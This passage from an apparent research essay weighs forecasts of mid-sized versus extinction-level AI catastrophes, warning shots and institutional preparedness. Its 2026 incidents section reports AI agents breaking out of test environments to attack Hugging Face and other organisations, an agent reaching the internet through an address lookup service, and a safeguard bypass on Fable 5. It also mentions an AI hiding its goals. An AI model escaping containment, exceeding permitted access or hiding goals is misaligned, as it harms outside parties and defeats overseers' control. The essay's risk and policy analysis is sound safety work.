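Only two of the 13 dated forecasts compared earlier have a death threshold in the middle band, between 100,000 deaths and a tenth of humanity. One of those, from the Delphi panel, also includes events that cause a $100 billion loss but kill nobody, and the other covers a world war from any cause. Of the remaining 11, three concern events with at least 50 deaths, and eight concern the loss of a tenth of humanity or something worse. The 13 are not a random sample, so these counts are only a rough guide.

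Within the middle range, epidemics get the most attention. Two expert panels have estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Probabilities for an AI-enabled war or blackout that kills 100,000 people are much harder to find, because the war forecasts do not separate AI's contribution and the cybercrime forecasts estimate financial losses rather than deaths.

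The upper band has a different problem because forecasters usually combine it with extinction. A probability of global catastrophe covers both. Saeri and colleagues put every outcome above a million deaths in the same category, so an expert who feared two million deaths and one who feared extinction would have given the same answer.

Evidence from the wider literature is mixed. Bales writes that ways AI could cause existential catastrophe without seizing power are "comparatively neglected" in academic work, but this doesn't show that smaller catastrophes are neglected. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, collected 28 scenarios for governments to plan for and classed only seven as existential, even though they chose the more severe scenario whenever several fitted. At the bottom of the range, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites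 more than 1,000 cases of harm or near-harm in the AI Incident Database. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, reports that the database held over 1,600 by September 2026. The cases include a self-driving car that hit a child and a scam that cost an 86-year-old woman nearly $1 million.

A better test of whether the middle range is neglected would be to count research papers, grants and news stories by the level of harm they discuss. None of the works discussed here reports such a count, so the evidence of neglect is strongest for forecasts of the middle range and weak for the range as a whole.

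### The loss of future generations

One reason for concentrating on extinction is moral. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see a greater difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two, as The New York Review of Books recounts. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was far greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* quotes his conclusion that human extinction would be "much worse than most people think".

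In *Existential risk prevention as global priority*, Bostrom (2013) argued that on many theories of value, even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous value. He conservatively estimated humanity's potential at 10¹⁶ or more future lives (quoted in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which is more than a million times the number of people alive today.

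The argument has four premises:

1. Humanity will have a very long future if it avoids extinction now.
2. Most lives in that future will be good.
3. It is a great loss if good lives never begin.
4. Humanity would recover from almost any smaller disaster, and its long-term future would be much the same.

The first premise fails if the risk of extinction stays high. Suppose each century is worth v and carries a probability r of extinction. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r. Survivors can expect 1/r centuries, counting this one, so the gain is f × r × v/r, or fv. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth only v, the value of one century. If each century is better than the last by the same amount, the most that cutting the risk can be worth rises to v/r. At a risk of 20% a century, that is five times the value of a single century,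 as an article on the University of Oxford blog Practical Ethics points out.

Defenders of the argument can reply that this is an unusually dangerous period. If the risk later falls to one in 10,000 per century, humanity can expect to last 10,000 centuries. But someone who thinks extinction is likely this century also has to explain why later centuries would be so much safer.

Most people don't find the second and third premises obvious. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. The respondents also expected the future to be only about as good as the present. Some philosophers reject the third premise because they think nobody is harmed by never being born.

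The fourth premise is safer to assume for the lower and middle bands than for the upper one. Humanity recovered from the Second World War, which killed less than 4% of people, but it has no experience of losing half its population within five years.

### Whether most people share this view

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess with members of the British and American public. They changed the death toll of the smaller catastrophe from 99% to 80% of people, to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who put them in the expected order then said which of the two differences was greater. The researchers classed people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80% and 100% of people dying. Other participants answered altered versions of the question.

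| Version | UK public | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have an extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the immediate victims and overlook the long term. However, the higher agreement with Parfit after the reminder does not prove that careful thought leads to his view, because the reminder directed people's attention to the long term. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to agree with him, which is weak evidence that careful thought has this effect.

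Among people who considered existential risk the most important cause, 24 of 28 (86%) found extinction uniquely bad in the standard version. The moral argument can therefore help explain why existential risk researchers concentrate on extinction. It explains press coverage poorly, because most readers do not share the view.

The public also does not treat extinction as its top priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American gave extinction from any cause a 5% chance this century, but thought the chance would have to reach 30% for extinction to become society's top priority. In another of their surveys, Americans ranked extinction sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

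Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants in an experiment how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before it became the top priority. Answering this question lowered the median probability they required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But it did not significantly change how they wanted to divide resources between extinction and everyday problems, so people do not seem to set priorities by multiplying probability by harm.

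### Comparing expected deaths

Doing that multiplication for Mara, the imaginary forecaster, shows how much the result depends on future generations. If death tolls within each band follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5, close to Clauset's estimate for wars, the average toll in a band is the square root of the product of its lower and upper limits.

| Worst event of the decade | Probability | Average deaths | Expected deaths |
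|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100,000 deaths | 33% | 2,240 | 740 |
| 100,000 deaths to a tenth of humanity | 5.5% | 9 million | 500,000 |
| A tenth of humanity or more, with survivors | 1% | 2.6 billion | 26 million |
| Extinction | 0.5% | 8.2 billion | 41 million |

Mara's answers imply 41 million expected deaths from extinction and about 26 million from smaller disasters. If she put the probability of extinction below about 0.3% and kept her other answers, the smaller disasters would outweigh it. Nearly all of the 26 million comes from the upper band. The lower and middle bands alone would outweigh extinction only if its probability were below about one in 16,000 (0.006%). Grilo's estimate of 0.004% for an AI malfunction this century is below that level, but most published estimates are far above it.

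Under the same calculation, the superforecasters' medians for 2100 in the 2022 tournament imply 45 million expected deaths from the upper band and 31 million from extinction. The AI experts' medians imply about 230 million and 250 million. The two groups disagreed widely about the level of risk, but both sets of medians imply that the upper band matters roughly as much as extinction if only people alive today count.

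Counting future generations changes the result. The second row below adds births at today's rate of about 130 million a year for five centuries, which is roughly how long humanity could expect to survive with a 20% risk of extinction per century. The third row uses Bostrom's estimate.

| Who counts | Lives lost in extinction | Expected loss at Mara's 0.5% | Probability above which extinction outweighs the rest |
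|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8.2 billion | 41 million | 0.3% |
| People alive today and five centuries of births | 73 billion | 370 million | 0.04% |
| Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives | 10 million billion | 50 trillion | One in 380 million |

This calculation leaves out births that never happen while survivors rebuild, and counting them would somewhat increase the estimated harm from smaller disasters. It also assumes that a smaller disaster would not affect the later risk of extinction.

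Using Bostrom's estimate, even someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible would rank it first. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. The comparison is fair for the table's last row, where a guess about the distant future determines the answer. But people who put the risk of extinction at several per cent can reach the same conclusion without relying on tiny probabilities or infinite losses, so the comparison is less fair to them.

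Expected deaths measure the size of a risk, not how much anyone can reduce it. Suppose a programme could remove either 1% of Mara's risk of smaller disasters or 0.1% of her risk of extinction. Counting only people alive today, the first option would prevent about 260,000 expected deaths and the second 41,000. If future people are included, using Bostrom's estimate, the second would save 50 billion expected lives. The moral argument therefore justifies concentrating on extinction only for people who give great weight to future generations, or who think the risk of extinction is both fairly high and fairly easy to reduce.

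### Why newspapers quote p(doom)

In September 2026, after Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, several outlets listed the p(doom)s of well-known people. In the Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) reported around 20% for Elon Musk and 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and noted that not everyone means the same thing by "doom".

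The same article included a chart of the Delphi panel's estimates of catastrophic harm by 2030, the highest of which was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. The article did cover mid-sized disasters, then, but in a way that made them easy to confuse with extinction. A reader who mistook the 21.5% for a p(doom) would have thought the panel was more pessimistic than Musk.

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that it distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. The article also shows how easily such numbers change when repeated. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's estimate for "the next decade" but then describes it as the chance of destruction by 2030, a period less than half as long.

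People can quote a p(doom) without a definition or a deadline, and extinction makes a more dramatic story than a smaller catastrophe. A p(doom) is easier to quote than a whole distribution, but so is any single point on an exceedance curve. LEAP's 62%, for example, would fit in a headline, although the writer would have to add that it refers to at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

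Harford says people often make such forecasts as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and only sometimes to help someone decide what to do. Even an accurate forecast may not help with decisions. Harford describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not seriously consider whether customers would want that power in mainframes, laptops or game consoles.

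A p(doom) has the same limitation, since a health minister can't use "10%" to decide whether to buy vaccines or back up hospital computers. An overall probability of 100,000 deaths would not help much more. A useful forecast has to give the kind of disaster as well as its size. But Harford sees an advantage in AIRO's smaller thresholds, because people can observe whether such losses happen and may learn something about larger risks from them.

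### The dispute over present harms and extinction

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many leading AI researchers signed it. Others objected that it would draw attention away from harms that AI was already causing. If researchers split into one group that studies discrimination and fraud and another that studies extinction, the disasters in between may get little attention.

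Richards and colleagues, writing in the magazine *Noema*, argued that attention, money and legislative time are limited, and that some measures to prevent extinction could make other problems worse. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but it could also reduce transparency and protect monopolies.

They thought extinction very unlikely while AI still depends on people, and argued that each step towards an economy without people would give humanity a chance to intervene. But they warned that AI could accidentally cause millions of deaths, for instance if a country built it into a nuclear strike system. They thought a flawed, fairly unintelligent system was more likely to cause such an accident than a superintelligent one.

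In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a *Time* article, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued against choosing between present harms and extinction risk because the two share root causes. Developers cannot reliably make AI systems do what they intend, and competition rewards companies for releasing systems before they are safe. As an example of a present harm, Brauner and Chan cited the Dutch tax authority, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud on the basis of AI risk profiles. They proposed independent audits, public oversight of computing power, human control of critical decisions and more spending on safety.

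These measures would also reduce the risk of many mid-sized disasters. But disasters with the same cause can need different remedies. An audit might stop a developer from releasing a model that helps terrorists make a virus, but once the virus is spreading, people need vaccines and hospital beds. Brauner and Chan accept that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

Some evidence suggests that talk of extinction does not crowd out other concerns. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. Funding and legislative time may work differently, since money or time spent on one problem can't be spent on another.

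In 2020, the risk researcher Seth Baum suggested a way to bring the near-term and long-term camps together. He argued that both had overlooked medium-term AI, meaning systems more advanced than today's but short of the most extreme forms that the long-term camp studies. Both camps have reason to care about this period, because it will bring serious harms and shape the institutions that have to manage more powerful AI. But Baum's category describes a period of time rather than a level of harm. An existing system could contribute to a war that kills a million people, and a much more advanced one could cause only minor accidents.

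The two camps were already working together more by 2025. Participants in the Delphi study rated discrimination, privacy, weapons and dangerous capabilities on a single scale of harm. The split therefore explains the 2023 debate better than it explains research in 2026.

### Whether extreme outcomes are easier to define

A question about extinction seems to need no threshold, but a forecaster who asks about a mid-sized disaster has to choose a death toll, decide what counts as one event, and perhaps decide how many dollars of damage to treat as equivalent to one death. This extra work might discourage people from asking about mid-sized disasters.

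A threshold such as "at least 100,000 deaths within a year" is as precise as "everyone dies", and survivors could check whether it had been met. The broader idea of existential catastrophe is harder to define than either, because it depends on whether a loss is permanent.

The difficulty of comparing severity explains the neglect of harms other than deaths better than it explains the neglect of wars and epidemics, which forecasters can compare by death toll. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms in their top category may not be equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with harms that kill more than 100 million people rather than more than one million. A few people instead skip the middle range because they expect AI to cause either extinction or no catastrophe.

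### Whether other institutions already plan for these disasters

Armies plan for wars and health agencies plan for epidemics, so AI researchers may reasonably think that others have the middle range covered. Britain's National Risk Register is a useful test of that assumption. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026), the register contains 87 risks, including pandemics, cyberattacks, power failures and a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. It also has a new entry on digital failure, which draws on the CrowdStrike outage.

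For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They estimate its likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for attacks, because attackers' plans change faster. Officials estimate a 5% to 25% likelihood for the new pandemic scenario, in which up to half the population develops symptoms.

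A reasonable worst case is roughly one point on an exceedance curve. It gives a hospital something definite to prepare for, but it doesn't show how likely a disaster ten times as deadly would be. The scoring also hides differences between large disasters. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, from the 2023 edition, described scales from 0 to 5 for several kinds of impact. The top score for deaths began at just over 1,000, so a blackout that killed 2,000 people and a pandemic that killed 200,000 would have received the same score for deaths.

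A badly chosen scenario can also leave planners unready for a disaster they expected. Pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for the way COVID-19 spread through people without symptoms, as Mengesha and colleagues note. The government has since widened its pandemic planning to cover all five routes by which diseases spread, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

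The register classes AI itself as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and not as a possible cause of a sudden emergency. Officials who assess a sudden risk such as a cyberattack must explain how AI could make it worse. The minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in February 2026 that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has a separate register for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system (Jarvis, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

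Mengesha and colleagues add that the classified assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with a yearly likelihood below one in 100,000. The two-year limit is stricter than the five years the 2026 guide gives for accidents. The likelihood floor would not necessarily exclude an AI catastrophe. AIRO's models estimated a 0.01% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity within twelve months, which is ten times the floor.

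Existing institutions plan for many of the disasters that AI could make more likely, though seldom for versions much worse than a reasonable worst case. AI researchers can therefore sensibly leave vaccine stockpiles and backup generators to others. This planning is a weaker reason to ignore how much AI adds to each risk, or to assume that somebody is ready for a loss of control that kills thousands of people.

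### Planning for capabilities instead of likelihoods

Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments work out what they would need to do in a wide range of crises instead of ranking AI risks by likelihood. They start with four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They choose three yes-or-no features for each class. For cyberattacks, these are whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few people have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval. They then look for a scenario to match each of the eight possible combinations.

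Next, they list 65 government capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. A rater judges each capability in each scenario: whether it would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. The rater then scores its effectiveness and side effects. A government can search the results for capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing much harm, or for those that are essential in the worst scenarios.

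In a pilot, the team rated 13 capabilities and found that governments would need to prepare all but one in advance. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. The capabilities required only in the existential scenarios were all forms of containment, such as cutting off an AI system's computing power. Existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis but were much less ready for loss of control, where some scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once.

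If these results hold up, much of the preparation for mid-sized crises would also help in the worst ones, and governments could begin it without agreeing on any probability. The evidence is thin so far. The researchers rated the capabilities themselves, with at most two ratings for each, and describe the numbers as illustrative.

The method also depends on some forecasting. The 28 scenarios count equally, so the seven existential ones have a quarter of the weight, far more than most forecasters would give them. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden weighting. They cite a similar exercise by US planners in the 2000s, in which 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism and skewed the list of capabilities towards terrorist attacks. A government that wanted a balanced list for AI would still need a rough idea of how likely disasters of each size are.

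## Whether a mid-sized catastrophe makes a worse one more likely

One disaster can change the odds of the next. An AI-enabled epidemic that killed 200,000 people might push governments to adopt rules that prevent a worse one. It might also leave them with overstretched hospitals, heavy debts and more hostile rivals when the next shock arrived.

### Warning shots and weakened states

A warning shot is a harmful event that leads people to act against a larger danger. For a mid-sized disaster to work as one, people have to notice it, blame AI, agree on a remedy that also reduces the larger risk, and keep to that remedy once the fear fades.

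Each step from a disaster to lasting safeguards can fail. A government may hide the disaster. As the Minab strike showed, people can agree that AI was involved and still dispute whether it was at fault. The remedy may address only the last disaster, such as a ban on one model, and a burdensome rule may lapse after a few quiet years. An AI system that hid its goals until it could win would give no warning.

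The response to a catastrophe can also make another one more likely. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The government then increased biodefence spending many times over, and more laboratories began working with dangerous pathogens. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American biodefence laboratory, so the response may have increased the number of people able to carry out such an attack.

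The opposite argument, that a disaster leaves people more exposed, also depends on several steps. The disaster has to damage something that protects people, such as hospitals or an arms treaty, or push governments into building military AI faster. These effects have to last until another shock arrives and make that shock more harmful. The argument fails if recovery is quick, or if the disaster reduces the threat as much as it weakens the defences. A war that destroyed most of the world's chip factories would make states poorer, but it would also slow the development of dangerous AI.

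The same catastrophe can make some later disasters less likely and others more likely. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors that they still use. The United States also invaded Iraq, which had played no part in the attacks, and the war killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. A government that blamed the wrong country for an AI-enabled attack could make a similar mistake.

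### When the effect changes sign

One expression can hold both arguments:

P(W | M) = r × P(W | M and R) + (1 − r) × P(W | M and no R)

Whether a mid-sized disaster makes a worse one more likely depends partly on how likely people are to respond to it effectively. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a worse disaster over the following 20 years is 2% if the mid-sized one does not happen, 1% if it happens and people respond effectively, and 4% if it happens and they do not. The mid-sized disaster then lowers the risk only if the chance of an effective response is above (4 − 2) ÷ (4 − 1), or two-thirds.

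An effective response requires all four steps of the warning-shot argument to succeed. If each step has the same chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the probability of an effective response, r, is that chance raised to the fourth power.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of an effective response | Risk of a worse disaster after M |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 3.3% |
| 80% | 41% | 2.8% |
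| 90% | 66% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 81% | 1.6% |

Even with an 80% chance at every step, the disaster makes a worse one more likely. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that a failed response leaves the risk at 4%. If it left the risk at 2.2%, the disaster would lower the overall risk whenever r was above 17%, which requires a chance of only about 64% at each step.

The effect therefore depends on the size of the disaster. A disaster that killed 60 people would hardly weaken a state, so even a modest chance of reform could make a worse one less likely overall. If a tenth of humanity died, everyone would pay attention, but the disaster might leave few governments able to act. The warning-shot argument is more plausible for the lower band and the weakening argument for the upper band, while in the middle band either effect could be larger.

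### Two nuclear accidents and an anthrax leak

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident caused no confirmed deaths, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion. By the end of the year, American nuclear companies had founded an institute that still inspects the industry's plants. Regulators also demanded better training and emergency plans. Each company had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident anywhere in the country could have turned the public against all of them.

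These reforms did not prevent a worse accident abroad. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was a Soviet design with dangerous flaws, and American rules did not apply to it. About 30 people died within months, and United Nations agencies later estimated that radiation could eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. Within five months of the explosion, governments adopted two conventions that remain in force, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping each other respond. Soviet engineers modified other reactors of the same type, though one at Chernobyl ran until 2000.

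Less than a week after the accident at Three Mile Island, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. The laboratory belonged to a secret weapons programme that broke an international treaty, and the programme continued for more than a decade after the leak. Russia did not admit that the military was responsible until 1992.

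The Sverdlovsk leak killed more people than Three Mile Island but led to far less reform, because the officials who knew the cause also controlled the investigation. Three Mile Island had an obvious cause, and many outsiders had the power to demand changes. An AI disaster inside a company or an army could resemble Sverdlovsk if outsiders had no access to the records. We cannot estimate r from these cases, however, because people tend to remember the disasters that led to reform.

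### The AI incidents and responses of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested the warning-shot argument on a smaller scale. None is known to have killed anyone or caused $1 billion in damage.

On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

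The directive followed only a warning. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it knew of no worrying bypass that had led to harm and that other public models could find the same flaws, though it had a commercial interest in calling the problem minor. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic kept a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and made a voluntary promise to give officials early access to its most powerful models.

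Actual harm followed the next month. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards and had not told them to target Hugging Face. It later acknowledged dozens more incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during tests, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

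OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Both the harm from the attack and the warning about Astra therefore seem to have contributed to OpenAI's response. OpenAI strengthened the barriers between its test environments and the internet, and expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

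The barriers failed less than five weeks after OpenAI announced them. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task found it could reach a service that looks up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time after a near miss. The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says frontier training now runs without live internet access.

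The European Commission responded to the summer's attacks more slowly. Its AI Office decided that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, described the first requests in October. On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their yearly sales, but the EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers a model that escapes during testing.

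| Response | What prompted it | What remained in early December |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls, 12 to 30 June | A warning | A new filter and voluntary promises |
| OpenAI's first pause, two weeks in the summer | An attack and a warning | Expanded monitoring and stricter isolation |
| OpenAI's second pause, 20 September to 1 October | A near miss | Training without live internet access |
| European Commission's requests, October | Attacks | The inquiry, with no formal investigation yet |

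The restrictions ended within weeks, while the technical controls lasted longer. None of the four responses created a new law. The Commission could act only because the EU had passed the AI Act two years before the attacks. Other changes may last longer, though they are harder to trace to a single incident. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for requiring developers to document the safety of each frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In November, OpenAI began a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which four outside organisations assess its systems from inside the company.

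The events of 2026 also show that a government can act before a disaster. The US government restricted Anthropic's models within days on the basis of a report, whereas the Commission had not opened a formal investigation almost five months after real attacks. But a quick response can have the wrong target. If Anthropic is right that many other models could find the same flaws, shutting off two models did little to protect anyone.

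Companies and governments could make a response more likely by agreeing on it in advance. Mengesha and colleagues describe "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises specific safety measures if a model reaches a defined level of danger. They warn that people may disagree about whether a model has reached that level, and that commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint. OpenAI's framework contained such a commitment, and the company did slow its work on Astra. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause training, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

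### Double catastrophes and recovery

In 2013, the risk researchers Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described a "double catastrophe". In their scenario, governments cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within a few years, so aircraft must keep replacing them. If a war or a pandemic stopped the flights, temperatures would rise quickly towards the level they would have reached without the spraying, just as survivors were struggling to grow food. The researchers thought the worst plausible outcomes included human extinction.

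Societies that rely on AI for protection could face the same problem. Suppose hospitals and power companies use AI to block AI-run cyberattacks. If a disaster cut power to the data centres running those defences, or frightened a government into switching them off, the hospitals and power companies would be exposed to attackers elsewhere whose systems still worked.

The First World War and the 1918 influenza pandemic are an example of two disasters combining. The war killed perhaps 20 million people. Its crowded camps and troopships helped spread the virus, and wartime censors discouraged newspapers from reporting it. The pandemic killed about 50 million people by a common estimate. Nobody knows how many would have died of influenza in peacetime, so the example supports the claim that one disaster can worsen another but doesn't show by how much.

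The danger also depends on how long the weakness lasts. If a second shock has a 1% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives during the recovery is about 5% if recovery takes five years and about 40% if it takes 50.

A society can be likely to recover from a catastrophe even if recovery takes a long time. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population in the mid-fourteenth century. The population took more than a century to recover, but governments, churches and universities survived. In 2020, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered disasters that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of humanity, and judged it unlikely that any of them would lead directly to extinction. This was partly because even the worst would leave hundreds of thousands of survivors, who could live at first on stored food and goods.

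This is good evidence against the idea that a single collapse would usually cause human extinction, but it does not cover a second shock that arrives before the survivors have rebuilt. Recovery might also be harder than the first industrial revolution, because people have already burned much of the coal that was easiest to reach. But survivors would have books, scrap metal and the knowledge that modern technology is possible.

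The argument that a disaster weakens defences against the next one has less support for smaller disasters. The bank reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, for example, left the financial system stronger. A mid-sized disaster is most likely to make a worse one possible if it starts a war or an arms race, because governments would then add to the danger as well as lose their defences against it.

### Why forecasts of small and large disasters depend on each other

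Some LEAP respondents made the warning-shot argument, expecting smaller disasters to bring protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that others said voluntary restraint by companies can replace government action, so such rules might not come. The June directive did not settle the matter, because the survey's question about government restrictions covered only a model's initial release.

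After a small disaster, a forecaster who accepts the warning-shot argument should lower their probability of a global catastrophe, while one who accepts the weakening argument should raise it. Separate forecasts for the two events can't show which argument a forecaster accepts. Suppose someone gives the same answers as LEAP's median expert, 62% for a major harm event by 2050 and 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity, and expects any catastrophe on that scale to follow a smaller event. Those answers imply about a 3% chance of the larger catastrophe if the smaller event happens, but not whether the smaller event would itself raise or lower the risk.

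| Effect of a smaller event on the later risk | Risk of a global catastrophe if one happens | Risk if none happens |
|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Doubles it | 2.5% | 1.2% |

Both rows average to 2% overall, but they have opposite implications for what a government should expect after a small disaster.

A mid-sized disaster is evidence about how dangerous the world already was. Suppose AI developers are equally likely to be careful or careless. If they are careful, the chance of a mid-sized disaster this decade is 10% and the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade is 1%. If they are careless, the chances are 50% and 5%. After a mid-sized disaster, the probability that developers are careless rises from 50% to 83%, and the risk of a global catastrophe is 4.3%. Even if new rules then cut that risk by a quarter, to 3.25%, it would still be higher than the 2.4% risk after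 a decade without a mid-sized disaster.

The disaster led to rules that made the world safer, but someone who compared only those last two figures would conclude that it had made the world more dangerous. A survey could separate the two effects by asking how likely governments are to respond to a smaller disaster with strict rules, how likely they are to do nothing, and what the risk of a global catastrophe would be in each case.
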